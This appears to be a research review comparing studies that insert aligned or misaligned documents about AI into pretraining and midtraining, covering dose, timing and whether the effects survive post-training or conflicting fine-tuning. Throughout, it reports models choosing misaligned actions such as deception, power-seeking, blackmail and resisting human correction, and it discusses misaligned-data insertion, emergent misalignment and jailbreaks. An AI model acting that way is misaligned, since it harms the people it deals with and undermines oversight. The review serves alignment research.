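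After post-training, adding 500 million aligned tokens at the very end did nearly as well as spreading 5.5 billion throughout (15.2% against 13.2%). With a system prompt that asked for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the two scored 9.4% and 9.3%. Adding documents only in midtraining did worse, at 24.2% without the prompt and 13.8% with it. Tice and colleagues conclude that late insertion gives most of the benefit, though midtraining alone gave only about half of it without the system prompt.

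A base model's score did not reliably predict its score after post-training. The aligned model with documents inserted after midtraining rose from 0.9% to 15.2%, while the one with documents inserted throughout rose from 9.2% to 13.2%. Tice and colleagues attribute such increases to a mismatch in the post-training data, which covers dangerous requests and toxic language but includes little about deception or power-seeking.

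The results for the misaligned set were stranger. Taken at face value, they show that a larger dose of misaligned documents made the finished model more aligned. The model with documents throughout received the same 500 million tokens in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, plus 5 billion more beforehand. Yet it was less misaligned both before post-training (50.8% against 67.2%) and afterwards (26.9% against 44.6%). After post-training, it was also less misaligned than the ordinary model (34.9%).

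Tice and colleagues suggest that early misaligned documents may make the behaviour easier for post-training to target, just as training on some toxic text made models easier to detoxify in the 4chan experiment. This cannot fully explain the reversal, which began before post-training. The model's misalignment fell sharply in the first 2,000 updates of midtraining, while it was still receiving misaligned documents at the same 1% share. The researchers found no fault in their setup that would explain the drop, but chance is hard to rule out with only one run per condition.

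### How much weight one run can bear

The study did not repeat its training runs, so the best evidence of how stable its findings are comes from an earlier version, dated December 2025. In that version, Tice and colleagues added documents only in midtraining and used far fewer of them, averaging 123 aligned or 87 misaligned documents per scenario. The documents were longer, so the totals still came to about 500 million and 400 million tokens. The rate of misaligned choices fell from 41% to 4% with the aligned set, which they combined with filtered data, and rose to 61% with the misaligned set. These results are close to those in the later version, so the effect of midtraining documents on base models appears stable.

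The findings after post-training changed more between versions. In the December version, the aligned model still chose the misaligned action 35% of the time without a system prompt. The closest equivalent in the later version, also trained on filtered data with documents in midtraining, did so 20% of the time. This difference shows that the size of the lasting effect depends on details of the experiment, but it doesn't measure random variation, because the documents and test prompts changed between versions.

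Tice and colleagues also withdrew one of their original findings, writing that they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". They had reported that further fine-tuning on harmless questions and code returned models to the levels of misalignment they had before post-training. When they repeated the test with much more data, models generally kept the levels they had after post-training.

How much the documents reduce general ability is uncertain for the same reason. Average scores on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% with aligned documents throughout, and to 47% with either late placement. Most of the larger drop came from two tests, ARC-Easy (85% to 74%) and PIQA (66% to 55%). When the researchers added the same documents to filtered data, those two scores hardly changed, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 35% to 24%. If the documents damaged a particular skill, scores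 on the same tests should have fallen both times. Some of the decline is probably ordinary variation between runs.

### Tests that resemble the documents

A two-choice question measures which action a model prefers when given both. It does not show whether the model would think of the misaligned action on its own or carry it out over a long task. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that their models are too weak for more realistic tests.

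The documents also resemble the test questions. Even the textbook scenarios, which had no documents of their own, came from the same question-writing model and cover similar risks. Results were much weaker when the training text looked different. In one variant, the researchers added 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. This reduced misaligned choices far less than the 500 million tokens of scenario documents did. Most of a novel is plot and scenery, so its token count overstates how much a model can learn from it about AI behaviour. The scenario documents also matched the questions more closely.

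Aligned documents also did not protect against emergent misalignment, where a model becomes broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. All four main models developed it after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained it on 340 million tokens of aligned or misaligned documents from the same collection, with no other data mixed in, followed by reasoning training that contained no safety data. On the two-choice scenarios, the models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On chat tests, models trained on either set were at least as aligned as the one with no extra documents, and neither set was consistently better. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the averages did not differ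 significantly.

This is fairly strong evidence that scores on the scenarios do not translate directly into behaviour elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that such documents cannot work. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents may need to come earlier in training.

### Whether the same quantity would be enough in a larger run

Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed quantity of documents would be enough for larger models. They raise the question because poisoning takes a near-constant number of documents across model sizes. They did not test this, since all their runs used the same model size and corpus size. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 5.5 billion tokens would be about 0.04%. If the share has to stay at 1%, a developer would need 150 billion tokens, or roughly 200 million documents of the same length.

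Inserted documents about AI seem likely to be diluted more than documents for a backdoor with no competing text, because ordinary text already contains plenty about AI, and the amount grows with the corpus. The filter removed about 46 billion tokens from the pretraining data, roughly nine times as many as the aligned documents added.

If that text competes with the aligned documents, removing it should make them more effective. Removing it lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 9% to 4% when the aligned documents ran throughout training, and from 6% to 2% when they appeared only in midtraining. When they came after midtraining, the filtered model did slightly worse, at 3% against 1%. After post-training, the differences were under 4 points and went in both directions. Competition from ordinary text therefore seems weak at this dose, but most of these rates are so close to zero that filtering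 could not have lowered them much further. A dose small enough to bring the rate down only halfway would be a better test.

### Moving a fixed dose

To separate the effect of timing from that of amount, researchers need to insert the same text at different points in training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) did this with short comments on ordinary documents. A language model wrote a comment on each of about 51 million documents, roughly a tenth of the corpus. The comments, called reflections, are in the first person and apply a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty, privacy and harm. Each reflection follows a special marker that also introduces the assistant's answers in post-training.

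The reflections average 53 tokens each and total 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of a 500-billion-token corpus. About half of the text they comment on came from documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful, and the rest was a random sample of benign text.

The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models with the reflections spread throughout training, concentrated in midtraining, or both, in which case the model trained on each reflection twice. They also trained an ordinary model and one without the harmful documents. The spread-out and midtraining models trained on the same tokens. All five models then trained on the same 300,000 example conversations, with answers written in the same voice as the reflections.

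Reflections improved the model's values more when they started early, and had little effect when added in midtraining. The model with reflections throughout chose the constitution's answer to four-choice questions 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model. It also made fewer risky choices in dilemmas that the reflections had not targeted, such as whether an AI should hide fabricated drug-trial results so that patients can keep the drug. Its choices across these dilemmas prioritised truthfulness and justice, while those of the midtraining and ordinary models favoured learning and creativity. In dilemmas about resisting human correction, however, the ordinary model made the fewest risky choices.

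Reflections in midtraining were enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a model. The two models with reflections in midtraining did at least as well as the one with reflections throughout, and all three did better than the models with none.

Minder and colleagues also ran the experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows the advantage, in percentage points, of spreading the reflections throughout training over adding them in midtraining.

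| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices | 4 | 19 |
| Harder questions about the constitution | 7 | 14 |
| All questions about the constitution | 9 | Similar |
| Resisting jailbreaks | None | None |

The researchers conclude that the benefit of starting early grows with the pretraining budget. That may be right, but they tested only two budgets, with one run per condition at each. The smaller models may also have been too weak for the dilemmas to show much difference between them, since all five made risky choices 63% to 67% of the time.

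The comparison does not show whether the effect depends on the number of reflections or on their share of the data. The smaller run used about 10 million reflections and the larger one about 51 million, but their share was near 0.5% in both. The larger run also had a larger model, a larger corpus and more tokens per parameter. If share alone determined the effect, it should have stayed the same, but the effect on risky choices increased. That increase could come from the extra reflections or from the larger model.

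The closest thing to a second dose is a set of small-scale variants in which only the harmful documents or only the benign ones had reflections. Both variants did worse on the constitution questions and on jailbreaks. Having fewer reflections could explain this, but so could the loss of a whole category of situations from each variant. The content of the reflections clearly mattered too, because replacing them with short summaries of the documents produced a model that did about as well as the ordinary one on the constitution questions.

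### Why the two studies disagree about timing

In the experiments on AI discourse, documents inserted late in training had the most effect on base models, and after post-training their effect nearly matched that of a dose eleven times larger. In the experiments with reflections, the same dose worked much better on values when it started early. The studies share a general idea but differ in nearly everything else, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

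| | Tice and colleagues | Minder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | Stories and articles about what AI systems do | First-person comments on ordinary documents |
| Early and late doses | 5.5 billion and 500 million tokens | 2.7 billion tokens each |
| Post-training | General-purpose | Written to match the inserted text |
| Main test | Scenarios like those in the documents | Constitution questions, untargeted dilemmas and jailbreaks |

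The choice of tests may explain much of the result. A model that has just trained on hundreds of documents about a scenario can answer a question about that scenario by recalling them. An untargeted dilemma requires something more general, which may take longer to develop. But the late documents also worked on the textbook scenarios, so recall of particular stories cannot explain the whole result.

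Post-training had opposite effects in the two studies. It shrank the large differences between the base models trained on AI discourse, but most of the benefit of the reflections appeared only after it. The model with reflections throughout made risky choices 2.8 points less often than the ordinary model before post-training and 18.2 points less often afterwards. Much of this advantage disappeared when Minder and colleagues used the same post-training prompts with ordinary answers instead of the matching ones. They argue that post-training has to connect the assistant to the character that the model learned in pretraining. The general-purpose post-training in the other study made no such connection, so that study may have understated what early documents can do.

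Both studies had unusual late training stages. In one, the AI documents made up half of the text in the extra stage after midtraining, far more than a developer would normally allow. In the other, the midtraining stage with reflections took nearly three times as many updates as the one it replaced, because each annotated document occupied its own training sequence. The two reflection models therefore trained on the same tokens but under rather different conditions.

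Neither study shows that early text is enough by itself, since every model that received documents or reflections early kept receiving them until the end of midtraining. Testing whether values learned early survive would require a run that stops the insertions partway through pretraining. The study of AI documents also lacks a run with 500 million tokens spread over the whole of training, which would show whether the late models did well because of when the documents came or because a tenth of the dose is enough regardless of timing. A 3-billion-parameter run of the kind used for the reflections takes about 6,300 GPU-hours, less than a third of what one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models needs.

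## Varying the amount of alignment documents in midtraining

Because pretraining takes so much compute, researchers who want a full dose-response curve for documents about AI have mostly added the documents when midtraining an existing base model. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens of documents, the same amount of ordinary text and 100 million tokens of instruction data takes about 1/300 of the compute that Tice and colleagues used for each of their main models. OpenAI adds that developers are more likely to adopt changes to midtraining than to pretraining, because they are easier to derisk.

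The disadvantage, as with any late insertion, is that the curve may not hold for the same documents spread through pretraining.

### A task that separates two motives

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) varied the dose of alignment documents from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. The experiments used two open Google models, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B, and GLM-4.5-Air, which has 110 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion for each token. They also tested fewer doses on a 4-billion-parameter Gemma.

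The documents describe an invented world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews. In one version, the clerks follow a charter with rules about factors such as a crew's skill and how few voyages it has had that year, but never about its price. In the other, they maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The documents imitate paperwork such as manuals, audit reports and meeting minutes. The control models were trained only on ordinary text.

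After midtraining and general instruction tuning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and pursuing profit lead to the same crew. These examples teach the task without indicating which motive is right. The test uses assignments where the two motives lead to different crews, so a model's choices show which one it has adopted.

The doses count repeated documents. The 190-million-token dose is 47,633 documents and the 1-billion-token dose is about 180,000, each shown four times. Ordinary text always made up the other half of the midtraining data, so a larger dose lengthened the stage but left the documents' share at 50%. The sweep therefore measures the effect of the amount of documents, but not of their proportion in the midtraining mix.

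### How the response changed with dose and model size

The table shows the percentage of 3,000 decisions in which each model chose the charter's crew after the ambiguous fine-tuning. The last column is the difference between models trained on the two kinds of document.

| Model | Document tokens | Charter documents | No documents | Profit documents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 1 million | 11 | 12 | 11 | 0 |
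| Gemma 4B | 5 million | 11 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemma 4B | 50 million | 12 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Gemma 12B | 1 million | 18 | 21 | 24 | −6 |
| Gemma 12B | 5 million | 39 | 29 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemma 12B | 19 million | 49 | 18 | 20 | 29 |
| Gemma 12B | 50 million | 65 | 22 | 12 | 53 |
| Gemma 27B | 5 million | 48 | 40 | 34 | 14 |
| Gemma 27B | 19 million | 46 | 32 | 30 | 16 |
| Gemma 27B | 50 million | 62 | 26 | 23 | 39 |
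| Gemma 27B | 190 million | 75 | 43 | 12 | 63 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20 million | 84 | 53 | 18 | 66 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90 | 37 | 5 | 85 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89 | Not run | Not run | |

In the two middle-sized models, the difference grew steadily with the dose. Increasing the dose from 5 million to 50 million tokens raised it by 38 points in the 12-billion-parameter model and 25 points in the 27-billion-parameter model. GLM-4.5-Air was already saturated at 190 million tokens, and about five times as much text did not raise its score.

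Small differences between these numbers mean little, because nearly every cell comes from a single run. The 27-billion-parameter control models differed only in how much ordinary text they had trained on, yet they chose the charter's crew from 26% to 43% of the time.

At equal doses, the 27-billion-parameter model showed differences that were about the same as the 12-billion-parameter model's or smaller, so it did not need fewer documents. In the experiments on memorization and invented facts, by contrast, larger models usually learned from fewer examples. GLM-4.5-Air responded more strongly at 20 million tokens, but it belongs to another model family, and Baines and colleagues used an earlier training recipe for that result.

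The 4-billion-parameter model hardly responded at any dose. It could do the task, since it chose the charter's crew 94% to 96% of the time when every fine-tuning example followed the charter. But after ambiguous fine-tuning, it chose the cheapest crew about 80% of the time, whatever it had read in midtraining. Baines and colleagues conclude that midtraining never influenced this model, but one result suggests a weak influence. When 2% of the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter, the version trained on 50 million tokens of charter documents chose the charter's crew 26% of the time, compared with 11% to 13% for the other versions. A dose above 50 million tokens might have had a clearer effect.

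### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

The researchers then tested how easily the effect could be undone by a counter-dose, a set of fine-tuning examples that favour the other motive. They replaced 164 of the 8,192 ambiguous examples (2%) with examples in which the assistant chooses the cheapest crew in violation of the charter. The table shows how often models then chose the charter's crew.

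| Model | Tokens of charter documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 favour profit | 164 favour profit, no charter documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 50 million | 65% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 27B | 190 million | 75% | 5% | 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 90% | 13% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | 89% | 17% | Not run |

The documents still had some effect in GLM-4.5-Air. They multiplied the odds of choosing the charter's crew over the cheapest one by about 19 with ambiguous examples, but only by about 3 with the 164 conflicting examples. So the conflicting examples removed most of the documents' influence, in addition to making every model more profit-seeking.

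The two doses look even further apart in tokens, but the ratio depends on which tokens are counted. The fine-tuning examples are 300 to 1,200 tokens long, so 164 of them contain about 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Training used only the loss on the assistant's answers, which make up around 2% of that text, or 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. The midtraining dose was therefore about 1,000 to 4,000 times larger than the full fine-tuning text and at least 47,000 times larger than the answers alone.

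The counter-dose had several advantages. It came last, its examples had the same form as the test, and the 8,028 ambiguous examples did not contradict it. With 32 examples per update, random shuffling would also put at least one conflicting example in nearly half of the 512 updates. The peak learning rate was ten times higher in fine-tuning than in midtraining, but the two rates are not directly comparable because fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

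In another test, 10% of the examples favoured the charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. This mixture also removed most of the benefit of midtraining, so removing it did not require examples that favoured only one side.

These results don't clearly show how many documents would offset one conflicting example, because the counter-dose pushed nearly all the models close to zero and the full results table goes straight from no conflicting examples to 164. A series starting at 10 or 20 would probably be more informative. There is some sign that a large dose of documents can help offset conflicting examples in the opposite direction. After 190 million tokens of profit documents and 164 examples favouring the charter, GLM-4.5-Air chose the charter's crew 38% of the time, compared with 77% for the control.

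The counter-dose changed the models' actions far more than their statements. GLM-4.5-Air could still recite the charter, and in conversation it endorsed following rules over making a profit about as often as before. Researchers who measured the response only with questions about the charter would have concluded that the effects of midtraining were intact.

### Rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated

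Developers hope that midtraining will cover situations missing from post-training. To test this, Baines and colleagues described all seven of the charter's crew-selection rules in the documents but fine-tuned the models on examples where only five mattered. This time, every fine-tuning example followed the charter, and even the control models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly.

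On the other two rules, 190 million tokens of documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in Gemma-3-27B. GLM-4.5-Air still broke the charter in nearly half of these cases, and Gemma-3-27B in most of them.

About half of the ordinary charter documents contain worked examples, in which a clerk applies the rules to particular crews. When the researchers replaced the worked examples for the two untaught rules with general descriptions, keeping the number of tokens the same, the gains shrank. The paper puts the reduction at "a factor of 0.73" for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 for Gemma-3-27B, which could mean either the share of the gain that was lost or the share that remained.

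A related test on Gemma-3-12B is easier to interpret. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model trained on 50 million tokens of the usual documents chose the charter's crew 65% of the time, compared with 22% for the control. With 50 million tokens of descriptions alone, without worked examples, it did so 37% of the time. On the dose curve for the usual documents, about 7 million tokens would give the same gain, so removing the worked examples weakened the documents about as much as cutting the dose sevenfold.

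A second experiment used an invented programming language, "Python 4", whose rules include ending every line with two semicolons. Baines and colleagues gave one set of models the same dose at every size and another set a dose proportional to the number of parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,024 examples, mostly programs that used four of the language's rules, and tested them on four other rules that appeared only in the documents. The table shows how often the models applied the four tested rules.

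| Model | Dose | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 40 million tokens | 39.1% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 40 million | 49.2% | 26.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 40 million | 40.6% | 10.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 22 million | 47.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56 million | 59.6% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million | 74.6% | 49.6% |

At the same dose, the largest model did no better than the smallest. Giving the largest model five times as many tokens nearly doubled its score before fine-tuning and made its score after fine-tuning almost five times as high. This is the study's best evidence that a larger dose can help an effect survive later training. But before fine-tuning, the 12-billion-parameter model scored higher with 22 million tokens than with 40 million, so differences of up to about 10 points may be noise.

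Fine-tuning on four of the rules made every model worse at the rest. The examples may have taught the models that those four were the only differences from ordinary Python. Baines and colleagues find the decline surprising and do not establish its cause.

### When later training supports the documents

Other studies have found larger or more durable benefits, usually when post-training was consistent with the documents. *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) trains models on documents that explain the principles behind a developer's specification, then fine-tunes them on answers that follow the specification. Baines and colleagues reproduced the paper's test of conflicting data on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and measured how often it misbehaved as an agent.

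With no conflicting examples, the misalignment rate was 6% with the documents and 44% without them. When 2% of the fine-tuning answers violated the specification, the rates rose to 31% and 65%. The documents' advantage fell only slightly, from 38 points to 34. In the trading task, by contrast, the advantage in GLM-4.5-Air fell from 53 points to 8.

The rest of the fine-tuning data may explain the difference. Here the other 98% of answers still supported the specification, whereas in the trading task they supported neither motive. But when 20% of answers contradicted the specification, the documents no longer lowered the misalignment rate, which reached 67%, the same as for the original instruction-tuned model. Another model, Qwen3-32B, was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only at 80%.

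The original paper's curve made midtraining look more robust than this. The curve started at a misalignment rate of about 50% with no conflicting examples, which left little room for an increase. Elsewhere, the same paper reports 5% for that condition, and Baines and colleagues measured about 3% when they tested the released model.

They also checked whether documents change what a model learns from fine-tuning or simply shift its attitudes directly. In these experiments, documents linked a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or pro-American values, and the fine-tuning demonstrated only the liking for cream cheese. If T is the strength of the linked value, the interaction is

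T(both) − T(fine-tuning only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

A positive interaction means that the two stages together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Across six models and two values, the interaction ranged from −0.04 to +0.20. Six of the twelve estimates were significantly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The reproductions varied the fine-tuning data rather than the number of documents, so they don't show how the benefit depends on that number.

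According to Baines and colleagues, *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026) also found benefits in several settings, but these were weaker when a model had to resist pressure or when later fine-tuning conflicted with the documents.

Anthropic's experiments come closer to testing a range of document doses. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. The improvement from the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning, although that training targeted harmlessness, so it reinforced what the documents taught.

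Kutasov and colleagues trained models on different amounts of text and expect further gains from larger datasets. Their smaller datasets were slightly different mixtures rather than random samples of the larger ones, so content changed along with amount, though they doubt this affected the results much.

OpenAI tested only one amount of documents, and its results were generally inconsistent. The blackmail test was an exception. The model trained on aligned documents did better on it than the one trained on misaligned documents, which is at least consistent with Anthropic's result. But the model trained on misaligned documents did better on a broader test of concern for human well-being.

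In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) also used one dose in their main comparison but varied the amount of later training. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals, and another on a similar number of question-and-answer pairs. The table shows both copies' scores on a test of reasoning about animal welfare after unrelated instruction tuning.

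| Unrelated examples afterwards | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

These examples erased the advantage even though, unlike the counter-dose in the trading task, they contained no arguments against the documents. The model was already instruction-tuned before it trained on the documents, which may have made their effect easier to overwrite. The comparison is also uneven, because the documents supplied 5.1 million training tokens and the answers only 0.19 million.

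### Why equal numbers of tokens are not equal doses

Because the documents' content varies so much, the dose in tokens is a poor predictor of how strong the effect will be. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave the same template to three language models and trained separately on the documents each one wrote. The scores were 46.7% with documents by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 38.4% with those by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 37.3% with those by Grok-4-Fast. They did only one training run per set of documents, so some of the gap may be chance.

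Training an assistant on explanations of why to behave well can reduce misalignment more than training it on good behavior alone. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of conversations in which an assistant declines to misbehave, which lowered its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, a similar amount of text lowered the rate to about 3%, and 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. Three million tokens of thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as the 85 million. These were chat transcripts, not midtraining documents, but the 28-fold difference in tokens needed is a strong reason not to compare doses by length.

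The effect of stories varies just as much. Anthropic's models became noticeably less misaligned after training on 14 million tokens of stories written for that purpose, while 881 million tokens of rewritten novels had a fairly weak effect in the study by Tice and colleagues. The two studies used different models and tests, so their token counts aren't directly comparable.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes similar difficulties with Gemini 3 Flash, where the researchers spent weeks without getting a positive result from midtraining. The documents that eventually worked combined a specific trait, a way to show it and a reason for the behaviour. The team did not test these features separately or publish the dose. Its early models could name the desired traits before they reliably acted on them, so teaching a model about a trait may take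 a smaller dose than changing its behaviour.

Variety can change with the dose as well. In the trading experiment, each larger set contained all the documents in the smaller one, which helps keep the content consistent. But the charter documents did not cover all 68 document types until the dose reached 50 million tokens, so part of the rise up to that point may come from more varied documents rather than more text. Researchers could separate the two effects by repeating a small, varied set and comparing it with a larger set at the same total number of tokens.
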